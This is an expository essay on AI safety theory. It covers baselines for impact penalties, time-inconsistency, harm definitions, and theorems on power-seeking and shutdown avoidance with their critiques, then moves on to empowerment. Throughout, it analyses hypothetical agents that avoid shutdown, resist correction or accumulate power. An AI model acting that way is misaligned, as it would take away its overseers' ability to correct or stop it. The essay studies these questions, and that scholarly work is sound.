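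The follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), traces the problem to the deviation measure. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, so removing an action changes the penalty. Reachability also depends on the agent's best policy, so it has the same problem. A penalty that depended only on the two states, such as whether the vase is intact in each, would be an ordinary reward function, and the agent would gain nothing by limiting its actions. This only partly solves the problem, since the agent could move to a state where going south has no effect, which gives up that action in practice while technically keeping it.

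Replacing the null action with a safer default will not remove time-inconsistency as long as the measure still depends on what the agent could achieve. One commenter suggested that an outside party could calculate the penalty as if the agent had kept all its abilities. Another pointed out that self-restriction is sometimes welcome, for instance when an agent gains one narrow ability instead of power in general.

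### Five substitutes

Several proposals replace the null action with something else. They differ in who makes the choice.

| Default | Who chooses it | What it requires | Failure it removes | Failure it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safe policy for the task | The designer | A safe action for every state the agent might meet | A crash as the standard | Gaps wherever the designer did not foresee a state |
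| The reference policy in the future-tasks method | The designer | A model that runs a second agent alongside the real one | Interference | None of its own, but it keeps any fault in the chosen policy |
| Always deferring to a human | The human, one decision at a time | A prediction of what the human would do | The need to list safe actions in advance | Human errors become the standard |
| What people expected | The people affected | A model of their expectations | Comparison with an unrealistic world | People get used to bad behaviour |
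| A contractual default | The parties, before the agent acts | A list pairing actions with cautious alternatives | Picking the default afterwards to suit oneself | A badly drafted list binds everyone |

For the car, a safe policy could be to follow the lane or pull over. Turner suggested in the comments on Vika's post that designers could train a "dumber" policy and use that as the stepwise default. The full agent would then be improving on a simple but acceptable driver. Someone would still have to decide what counts as acceptable driving before training the simpler policy.

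The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues, which pays the agent a bonus for a future task only once an imaginary second agent could have completed it too, lets the designer choose what that reference agent does until the task arrives. If the task is to reach some goal state $g$ in a deterministic world, the slower of the two agents determines its value:

$$\min\big(R(s; g),\, R(s'; g)\big)$$

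where $s$ is the real agent's state and $s'$ the reference agent's. This is closely related to relative reachability. For any two numbers, $\max(a-b, 0) = a - \min(a,b)$, so the loss in reachability equals the reference agent's reachability minus the expression above. The real agent can't change the reference agent's reachability, so maximising the bonus amounts to minimising the relative reachability penalty, apart from how the two methods weight goals and time steps.

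The method is therefore only as good as its reference policy. If the episode starts with the car in motion and the reference policy is to do nothing, the reference car crashes. The minimum is 0 for every goal that needs a working car, so the agent gets no bonus for keeping its mirrors. If the reference policy follows the lane instead, the agent does get a bonus for keeping them.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes Vanessa Kosoy's 2021 proposal, which comes from delegative reinforcement learning, a setting in which the agent can hand any decision to a human. The baseline is how well the agent would do, on average, if it handed over every decision. On the winding road, a person would steer. This baseline is harder to apply to work that no person could do, or do as fast, because deferring would mean the work doesn't get done.

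Measuring impact against what people expected works better than the inaction baseline in some cases. If another driver falls asleep and drifts into your lane, you feel the impact because you expected them to stay in theirs. The inaction baseline compares this with the driver never having left home. If every driver is judged this way, the roads in the comparison world are always empty, so ordinary traffic counts as an impact on you. But if a car clips a mirror every week, people soon expect it, and the damage no longer counts as an impact under an expectation baseline. Expectations are therefore more useful for explaining what feels like an impact than for setting a penalty.

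The contractual default comes from insurance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes charging an agent a toll before each action with outside consequences. The toll is the risk of the action minus the risk of a safe default, which is the option that commits the agent to least while serving the same intent. For sending an email, the safe default is saving a draft, and for paying an invoice, it is preparing the payment for someone to approve. The contract also names a separate null action, which is used to determine whether an action is subject to a toll. No toll applies if the action changes nothing in the outside world compared with the null action, or if the agent can easily reverse the change by itself.

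Chen insists that the contract fix the defaults in advance, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the risk is 100 for paying an invoice, 10 for drafting the payment, and 60 for doing nothing and missing the deadline. If drafting is the default, paying adds 90 to the risk. An operator who could pick the default afterwards would choose doing nothing, which reduces the added risk to 40.

The toll never falls below zero, so an action safer than the default has a toll of zero. A contract with a dangerous default would therefore recreate the winding-road problem, since anything better than a crash would have no toll. But Chen calculates both risks by assuming a fixed policy for the agent's later actions instead of the best one available. That should remove the cause of time-inconsistency that Armstrong identified.

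### Harm compared with what?

Definitions of harm need a default too. On a common account, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define the harm that an AI expects from a decision $d_1$ in situation $c$, relative to a default decision $d_0$, as

$$\Omega(d_1, d_0, c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\, Y_{d_0} - Y_{d_1}\} \mid c\big]$$

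Here $Y$ is 1 if things turn out well and 0 if they don't, and the expectation is over the AI's own model of the world. If the default decision leads to a crash, $Y_{d_0}$ is 0, so $\Omega$ is 0 for every decision and nothing the car does counts as harm.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) penalizes the harm rate, the probability that a person does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. In the paper's example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two stages, and medication is the reference because it is less drastic. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but has a harm rate of one half. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to one quarter.

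These figures depend on which treatment is the reference. The second round totals 12 with surgery and 11 with medication, so at least one patient would have done better with surgery. If surgery were the reference, giving that patient medication would count as harm. Li and colleagues want the treatments ordered beforehand, for example by severity or cost, and this is a judgement about which kind of mistake matters more. They also allow the reference to be a whole policy, such as current practice, instead of a fixed action.

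Another difficulty is that each patient receives only one treatment at a time, so nobody can observe both outcomes. Li and colleagues have to assume how strongly the two outcomes are correlated, because data on single treatments can't reveal it, and they recommend trying a range of values. They tested their method on data from 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with one of four drug combinations as the reference. At one penalty weight, the method reduced the estimated harm rate from 0.268 to 0.081 if the outcomes were uncorrelated, but only to 0.113 if they were perfectly correlated. The average outcome fell from 6.06 to 5.11 in the first case and to 5.25 in the second.

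### Defaults that are safe by assumption

Overman and Bayati's method, which extends AUP to language-model agents, guarantees that the long-run rate of bad outcomes will not exceed a chosen target. It raises the penalty weight after each bad outcome and lowers it after each good one. At a high enough weight, the agent always takes the baseline action, and the proof assumes that this action never causes a loss. On the winding road, with the null action as the baseline, each increase in the weight would push the agent closer to crashing.

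They also tested the method on text-based adventure games, which have no null action. There, the baseline is the available action with the fewest ethical violations, according to a language model. Only violations beyond that minimum count as a loss, so the baseline is harmless by definition, even when every option is bad. In one game, the violation rate was 21.5% without a penalty and 10.9% with a target of 10%, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. An agent that always took the baseline action earned 35. In a separate check, four baseline actions all kept the rate within 1.1 percentage points of its target. This is expected if the method keeps adjusting the weight until the rate is right, provided that each baseline is safe.

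*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a purely symbolic null action as its baseline, rather than a harmless action chosen from those the agent can take. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In the paper's model, an assistant can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. None of these is quite doing nothing, since waiting prompts a reply and switching off ends the assistant's work. The null action therefore has its own model of how the world would change over one step if the assistant did nothing.

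The assistant can't see the true state of the world, so the penalty compares beliefs. For each auxiliary goal, it takes the difference between the value the assistant expects after its action and the value it would expect after the symbolic null action. If the goal is a working off-switch, and the assistant believes the switch will work with probability 0.95 by default and 0.6 after the action, the difference is 0.35. This provides a default in every state, but the assistant can never take the null action, so nobody can check the default by observing the result.

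*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also puts the default outside the agent's set of actions. It defines baseline value as what people would get, judged by their own preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. This includes the results of whatever they would do themselves. In the paper's gridworld, the baseline value is 7.8. About 4.1 of that comes from the world staying as it was at deployment, and the other 3.7 comes from improvements that people would continue to make.

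An agent that froze this world would have no impact when measured against the starting-state baseline, but people would lose the 3.7 in value. The paper measures catastrophe on a scale from the baseline value down to the value of a world unrelated to human preferences, which is 0 in this example. Freezing the world would move it 47% of the way down that scale.

### "By default" and "should"

In a comment on Vika's post, adamShimi asked whether an impact measure should evaluate its baseline, since the default outcome is sometimes what should happen but can also be a pedestrian's death. Vika answered that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. If someone dies while an agent is not deployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

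This is a good description of how a baseline works once somebody has chosen it. We can find out where a driverless car would end up if its controls froze, whether or not we like the answer. But the car has several defaults, all of them factual. If the controls freeze, it crashes. If the computer hands over, the passenger steers. If nobody had installed the computer, the owner would have been driving all along. The facts don't determine which of these to use, and we reject frozen controls because they lead to a crash.

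This kind of judgement is explicit in most of the substitutes, which use the action with the fewest violations or the one that commits the agent to least. Turner described the simple policy as a way to encode "what should happen normally". The no-agent baseline is the closest to pure description, but choosing it still affects what the agent is held responsible for. If a computer takes over from a human driver, it is compared with that driver, so it has to match a careful one but can knock mirrors off cars and still beat the baseline if it replaces a drunk who would have crashed.

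## How does a choice of goals decide which actions count as power-seeking?

Theorems about power-seeking use a goal distribution instead of a comparison world, which avoids the need to define "doing nothing." Someone still has to choose the distribution, and a different choice can reverse which of two states counts as more powerful.

To define POWER, Turner and colleagues average a state's optimal value over the goal distribution, then apply two corrections. Attainable utility also uses optimal value.

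One correction subtracts the reward for the state the agent is already in, since the agent can no longer affect it. The other deals with discounting. An agent that earns 1 on every step has an optimal value of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$, so the average tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Without the reward for the current state, the weights on the remaining steps add up to $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by the inverse puts the result back on the scale of a single reward:

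$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the goal distribution and $V^*_R(s, \gamma)$ is the optimal value of state $s$ under reward function $R$. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

The paper's running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left into one room, right into another, or into a shutdown state that it can never leave. It can't return to the start. Each room has an entrance and two further states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of those two indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in only one of them and has to leave the other after one step.

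Suppose the reward for each state is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state, the agent gets the same reward on every step, and that reward averages 1/2:

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left[\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{2}\right] = \frac{1}{2}$$

An agent in either of the right-hand room's two lasting states can settle in whichever has the higher reward. The higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so each state's POWER is 2/3. The left-hand room's lasting state has an intermediate POWER, about 0.59 for $\gamma = 0.9$, because the agent can visit the neighbouring state only on every other step.

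### A goal distribution that favours shutdown

These figures depend on the uniform draws. If all the weight is on a single goal, with a reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1, the maximum. The right-hand room then has a POWER of 0, because the agent can't get from there to the shutdown state.

Turner and colleagues point this out. A second quantity they use, optimality probability, also depends on the reward distribution. It is the probability that at least one optimal policy takes a given action. Suppose we close off the left-hand room and let the agent maximise its long-run average reward. Shutdown is then the best of three lasting states with probability 1/3 under independent uniform rewards, and with probability 1 under the shutdown-only distribution.

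POWER and optimality probability can also disagree. In one of the paper's examples, an action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and the alternative leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. The first state lets the agent choose among three long-run outcomes instead of two, but going there is a detour unless the extra outcome is the best one. Because POWER is an average over goals, it can be higher for one state even when most of those goals make the other action optimal.

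### Rearranging the rewards

Turner and colleagues compare each distribution with its own rearrangements to find a result that doesn't depend on one distribution. Each rearrangement comes from a permutation, which reassigns the same rewards among the states. The set of all rearrangements of a distribution is its orbit.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example from the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or stay alive and get either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is worth 10 in two of them, so staying alive is best in the other four.

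In these theorems, a claim that one action beats another holds for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, the first action is strictly better under at least as many members as the second is. Ties don't count against the claim, so the first action must be at least as good as the second under at least half of each orbit's members.

The shutdown-only goal is still allowed, but it belongs to an orbit of eight goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 to a different state. For an agent that maximises average reward, shutting down is best under one of these goals and staying on is best under four, each of which rewards a state that the agent can keep visiting inside the rooms. The other three reward the start or an entrance, which the agent can't revisit, so its long-run average is 0 whatever it chooses.

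The proof pairs up goals by swapping each state in the left-hand room with its counterpart on the right. This turns every route through the left-hand room into a route through the right-hand one. If a goal makes going left strictly better, the swapped goal makes going right strictly better. Repeating the swap restores the original goal, so no two goals turn into the same one, and the goals that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right. The right-hand room also has an option with no counterpart on the left, because the agent can stay in either of its states. The opposite claim, that most distributions favour going left, is therefore false.

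### What the environment has to be like

The theorems apply to finite MDPs in which rewards depend only on the state and the agent follows an optimal policy. In the table, a "route" is how much discounted time the agent spends in each state under some policy. One set of routes contains a copy of another if swapping pairs of states turns every route in the second set into a route in the first.

| Claim, for most goal distributions | Condition | Discount factor |
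|---|---|---|
| State $s$ has at least as much POWER as state $s'$ | The routes from $s$ contain a copy of every route from $s'$ that is the only best one for some goal | Any |
| Action $a$ leads to at least as much POWER as action $a'$ | The routes after $a$ contain a copy of those after $a'$, and the agent can't return to the current state after $a'$ | Any |
| Action $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal as $a'$ | The same copying condition holds, and the agent can reach the states beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of these actions, or an equivalent one, in the current state | Any |
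| The agent is at least as likely to end up in a larger set of long-run patterns as in a smaller one | The larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and neither shares a state with any other pattern that could be the only best one | 1 |
| The agent is at least as likely to end up elsewhere as to stay forever in a given state | It could also stay forever in at least one other state | 1 |

The POWER results also require that rewards can't be arbitrarily large. At a discount factor of 1, only the agent's long-run average reward matters. "Long-run patterns" are the shares of time the agent eventually spends in each state.

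The shutdown result comes from the last row. Designers often model shutdown as a terminal state, one the agent can never leave, so an agent that tends not to stay there forever must tend not to enter it. This step works only for terminal states, because a robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room forever may still stop there for a while. If the agent could stay forever in at least three states, including shutdown, the opposite claim, that it tends to end up in shutdown, is false.

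For the action of shutting down, this proof covers only agents that maximise average reward. POWER changes smoothly with the discount factor, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at $\gamma = 1$ also does so when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether the same holds for optimality probability.

Majority comparisons also can't always be combined into a longer ranking. If half of an orbit ranks A above B and half ranks B above C, the two halves may have no members in common, in which case no member ranks A above B and B above C.

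Turner and Tadepalli also quantify the majority. If the larger set contains $n$ copies of the smaller one, the larger set is preferred under at least $n$ times as many members of each orbit as the smaller set is. It is therefore at least as good as the smaller set under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the members. This bound is 2/3 with two ways of staying alive, as in the Pac-Man example, and 99.9% with 999.

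### Which outcomes count separately?

The majority depends on how finely the modeller divides up the outcomes. If the modeller counts the cherry and the apple as a single outcome, "alive", there is one way of being alive and one way of being dead, so neither has a majority.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns this into an objection by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state represents something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of every route through either room, so the same theorem implies that entering it is the better choice under most goals.

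According to Thorstad, this leaves a defender of the theorems with two options. One is to accept that agents would tend to enter Dreamland, in which case designers could avert the danger by building a Dreamland. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would see no real difference between one sheep-counting state and another. But then the number of states doesn't determine what the agent does, so we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

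The best reply is to attach rewards to features of the world instead of to every state. Turner and Tadepalli do this in a second example, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the reward depends on which items the player is carrying. A thousand sheep-counting states with the same items are then one outcome, while an agent that stays active can still acquire many different combinations of items. This preserves the result for agents that care about such features, but somebody has to choose the features. Dreamland shows that a diagram of states isn't enough to predict behaviour, but it doesn't show that staying active is useless for most goals about the outside world.

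Which actions count as power-seeking can also depend on what the goals reward. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down a ladder. If goals reward the moves themselves, at least four times as many favour one of the other moves as favour climbing down, so the player usually dies. If goals reward what is on the screen much later, most favour climbing down, because the player can reach far more screens by staying alive.

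### Agents that aren't optimal

Real agents rarely find the best policy. Turner and colleagues note that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that a person has the power to win. They therefore define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows of for each goal. In their example, an agent can end in one of five states. Three are easy to reach, but the other two each require a single action hidden among a vast number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. This rises to 3/4 once it can reach the three easy states, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five. One side of the environment has two easy states, and the other has one easy state and the two hidden ones. An agent that hasn't found the hidden actions has more power on the first side, while an optimal agent has more on the second.

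Turner and Tadepalli also drop the theorems' assumption of optimality and replace it with retargetability, the property that changing an agent's parameters, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. More exactly, a decision rule is retargetable from set A to set B if some permutation turns every parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B. If $n$ suitable permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least $n$ times as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A.

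Many rules pass this test. In the Pac-Man example, an agent that picks the worst outcome also stays alive in four of the six orders. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to stay alive in two orders and has an even chance in the other four. A rule that always sends the agent into the ghost fails, because no change of parameters makes the agent do anything else.

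An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also passes. It survives with probability 2/3 whatever its parameters, even though it isn't trying to survive. The tendency in these theorems comes from the number of outcomes on each side, and it can appear without anything we would ordinarily call seeking power.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. In their example, DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for video games, never learns to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change in the rewards can send it elsewhere. Algorithms that explore more widely can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword is worth more than the key in the first one. Swapping the two rewards then changes where the agent goes. Turner and Tadepalli label their extension of this argument to real agents as speculation. It assumes that different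 rewards in training would give an agent different internal goals.

### Does anything make the permutations equally likely?

Counting the members of an orbit gives each the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that some members may be more likely than others in practice. They write that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions. But we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

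Turner (2022) goes further in the abstract of the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, arguing from the theorems that, since most possible goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent would "very probably resist correction". This treats the share of possible goals that conflict with ours as if it were the probability that a real agent has such a goal.

Thorstad's main objection is to this step. In the eight-state example, an agent will shut itself down if it values shutdown at 3, the two further states in the left-hand room at 2 each, the two in the right-hand room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. The same values can be assigned to the eight states in 1,680 distinct ways, and for an agent that maximises average reward, shutdown is the only best choice in 321 of them, about 19%. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the other assignments matter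 only if it could easily have ended up with one of them.

Thorstad compares this with a person who could either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person, but that doesn't mean a slightly different upbringing would have produced one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making this person any more likely to be a criminal. Thorstad expects a capable agent to be more like this person than like a random draw, because it can learn values and trains on reasonable, if imperfect, data.

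This objection shows that "probably" doesn't follow directly from "most permutations", but it doesn't show that the goals of trained agents are safe. As part of his evidence on that question, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it answered no and gave moral reasons. Turner's thesis already contains a reply, which is that an AI may know what people want without acting on it. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is therefore better evidence of what it knows than of what it would do.

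A stronger reply would use the goals that training could produce. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set as all goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns a goal from this set and then, in a new situation, chooses between shutting down and avoiding shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

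A baseline that excludes goals ruled out by training is better for prediction. Suppose a robot is trained only in rooms without an off-switch. Its rewards would be consistent with both a goal that includes being switched off at the end of the day and one that includes staying on all night, so the forecast depends on how much weight each goal gets. Weighting them equally is an assumption here too, since a learning algorithm may be much more likely to arrive at one than the other. Thorstad lists the result that uses this baseline among the extensions of Turner and colleagues' model, and expects many of the same objections to apply to those extensions.

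### Power without a particular goal distribution

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how much we can say about an agent when we know almost nothing about its goals. It models the agent's situation as a decision tree, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. At each position in the tree, the agent can bring about any of a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

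Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility and has a utility function drawn from an unknown distribution. That distribution must meet three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely a utility function is, no region of possible utility functions may have zero probability, and the agent must almost never be indifferent between all outcomes. The table shows the results when such an agent chooses between positions A and B.

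| A is more powerful than B if | The random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | More likely to be A than B |
| A offers every lottery that B does, along with every slight variation on it | A, with probability 1 |
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to be A as B |
| A offers every lottery that B does, along with every slight variation on it, once we relabel the outcomes | More likely to be A than B |

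The third row is the weakest because extra lotteries aren't always useful. Suppose position B gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while position A offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns B's lottery into A's first one, so A has a copy of B's lottery plus an extra one. But the third outcome has a probability of 1/6 in every lottery, so the agent's choice depends only on the first two. It chooses A if it prefers the second outcome to the first and B if it prefers the first, and the two preferences are equally likely.

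Survival fits the first row reasonably well. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could usually bring about the same lottery by doing nothing. The argument therefore relies on the null action again, this time as an assumption about what a living agent can do.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible positions can predict the random agent's choices. Suppose there are four outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one of them and gives the other three equal chances. Position B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one expects a utility of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that wants only one outcome expects 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please, and permuting utilities among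 outcomes does not determine this.

POWER avoids such gaps by fixing a distribution over goals, which lets it assign a number to every state. But the resulting ranking may not predict the choices of agents whose goals are drawn from a different distribution, even one that treats all outcomes alike.

Tarsney responds that the gaps matter less when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. For every expected-utility maximiser, such a position is at least nearly as good as any alternative. If many others can check future agents, however, most of those agents' choices will involve trade-offs that these definitions can't rank, and Tarsney thinks we may then learn little from the results.

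### Random goals and real decisions

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that having power differs from pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help with most people's goals, but few people try to become one, because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail. To predict that an agent will pursue resources, we need to know what it would give up to get them.

Gallow models an agent whose desires are random. The strength of its desire for each possible world is drawn independently from a symmetric distribution, and all these distributions have the same mean. Each act leads to its own set of possible worlds, so the agent can care about how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself. In a one-off choice between any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. With three acts available, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, even if one brings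 far more resources than the others.

This result doesn't conflict with Turner and colleagues' theorem, because the result compares complete plans and the theorem compares individual actions, which many plans can share. Suppose an agent can take one of five prizes, and each day it can either take that day's prize or wait for the next. Any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. But four of the five plans begin with waiting, so if all five prizes have the same chance of being the best, the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5. Claims about power-seeking are usually about an early step that many plans share, and the even chance between two complete plans is little guide to how likely that step is.

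Gallow accepts that an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that leave it more choices later. If the desires are drawn from a common normal distribution, the agent is also more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. It also tends to preserve its own desires. In Gallow's example, an agent chooses between two prizes and can first change its desires so that it will certainly take the first prize. The agent keeps its desires in two of the three possible worlds, so if each world is equally likely to be the best, it keeps them with probability 2/3.

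None of these tendencies is a drive to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives a round, it gets the same choice again. Random desires make it more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices.

The roulette result also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. It relies on treating "safe at once", "safe after one round" and "safe after two rounds" as different worlds that the agent may value differently. If the agent cares only about whether it ends up alive or dead, playing can never raise its chance of living. Half of the random agents then prefer to live, so they take the safe option. Gallow defends the finer division by arguing that real agents may care about how they reach an outcome. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how strongly they care.

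One commenter argued that the vast majority of random goals would favour gaining control early and using it later. Gallow answered that it was not at all clear what random desires would lead to in the decision under discussion. Tarsney replies more specifically that power can be worth some risk. If a position offers every lottery that the alternative does, along with every slight variation on those lotteries, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough chance of a bad result to reach that position. How small that chance must be depends on the agent's goals.

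### From counting goals to predicting an agent

The theorems assume nothing about what real agents want, and they would hold even if every agent ever built wanted to be switched off. If an environment meets the conditions, the action with more options ranks at least as high as the alternative under at least half of the goals in every orbit.

Forecasting an agent's behaviour requires probabilities for its possible goals. In the Pac-Man example, suppose training makes each of the two orders in which death is best 45% likely, and each of the other four 2.5% likely. The agent then has a 10% chance of staying alive, even though staying alive is the better choice under four of the six orders. A forecast also requires evidence that the states in the model correspond to differences the agent cares about, and that the agent makes decisions in a way that resembles one of the rules in the theorems.

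Predicting harm to people requires further premises. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent would pursue power, and that it would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues prove theorems about the agent's own options, but only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent with a greater ability to achieve its goals could use it to save whales, if that is its goal.

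Tarsney gives an example in which friends don't compete for power. They order a pizza together, and each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend can then bring about any outcome, and none loses anything by it. When agents want different things and refuse to defer to each other, one agent's ability to get its way limits the others', so the conjecture is more plausible where goals conflict. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

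Orbits also leave out how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. One agent might value the apple at 10 and being switched off at 9.9, while another values them at 10 and 0. Each counts as one goal in favour of staying on, but the first would give up at most 0.1 in value to prevent a shutdown, and the second up to 10.

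## What does empowerment assume about the actions an agent could take?

Empowerment needs a set of actions the agent could take, but no comparison world or goal distribution. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as a drive for animals and robots with no particular goal at the moment. An agent that doesn't know what to do could at least keep its options open, by staying in a position where it can do many different things, like a rich person or a high-ranking chimpanzee.

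To count those options, they treat the agent's actions as a message, the world as a noisy telephone line, and the agent's sensor as the receiver. The mutual information between message and reception depends on the line and also on how the sender uses it. Empowerment is the highest value that any use could give, known as the channel capacity, so it depends on the line alone. For a sequence of $n$ actions and the sensor reading that follows it, the formula is

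$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_t, \dots, a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t, \dots, A_{t+n-1};\, S_{t+n})$$

When nothing is left to chance, this is still the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

### What an agent could do and what it does

Suppose a robot can send a vase to the shelf or the table, but its arm slips 10% of the time and the vase ends up in the other place. For someone who knows which action the robot took, the remaining uncertainty about the vase is

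$$0.1 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.1} + 0.9 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

Mutual information is the uncertainty before learning the action minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. The table shows the mutual information for three robots that differ only in their habits.

| How often the robot chooses the shelf | How often the vase ends up there | Uncertainty before learning the action | Mutual information |
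|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | 82% | 0.68 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Always | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

No other habit gives more than 0.53 bits, so all three robots have an empowerment of 0.53. This is their potential influence, and the last column shows the influence they exercise. Exercised influence can never exceed empowerment because the maximisation includes the agent's actual behaviour, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out.

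Exercised influence in this sense has little to do with purpose. The robot in the first row could be choosing its action by coin toss and would get the same score. The robot in the last row puts the vase on the shelf every time, and the vase is usually there because of the robot, but the robot scores zero because its action never varies.

The maximising distribution, here the even split in the first row, is used only to score the robot's situation. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the calculation to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left. Even an agent that seeks empowerment wouldn't normally choose its actions from that distribution. They illustrate such an agent with a cart that has a pole hinged to its top and chooses its pushes to maximise empowerment, without being told to balance the pole. Balancing takes precise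 pushes, but the score for each position depends on the whole range of pushes the cart could make from there.

Taking the maximum also means that adding redundant actions to the list doesn't change empowerment. Suppose the robot can also toss the vase so that it lands on the shelf or the table at random. With equal weight on all three actions, the mutual information would be 0.35 bits, but the maximising distribution gives the toss no weight, so empowerment stays at 0.53 bits. Listing an action twice doesn't change empowerment either.

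Empowerment has to be calculated by setting the agent's actions rather than observing them. If a robot switches on its headlamp whenever it sees dark clouds, the lamp predicts rain, so the mutual information between lamp and rain is positive even though the lamp doesn't affect the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore treat each action as an intervention.

### The actions on the list

Empowerment doesn't require a null action, but several other modelling choices serve as a baseline, most obviously the list of actions available to the agent. Suppose one room has three doors that open with a push, and another has one such door and four that need a code. A robot that can push doors or stay put has four options in the first room (2 bits) and two in the second (1 bit). If the modeller adds typing the codes to the list, the robot has six options in the second room (2.58 bits), making it more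 empowering than the first.

The robot doesn't have to know the codes, either, because the maximisation covers every sequence of digits the robot can physically type, including the right ones. Turner and colleagues' lottery ticket raises the same problem for POWER.

### The sensor and the horizon

Klyubin and colleagues tested how the choice of sensor affects empowerment on an infinite grid. The agent can stay put or move one square in any of four directions, so in five steps it can reach 61 squares, which gives $\log_2 61 \approx 5.93$ bits. They then added a box and varied whether the agent could push it and whether the agent could sense its position.

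| | Agent senses only its own position | Agent also senses the box's position |
|---|---|---|
| Box can't move | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | The same |
| Agent can push the box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

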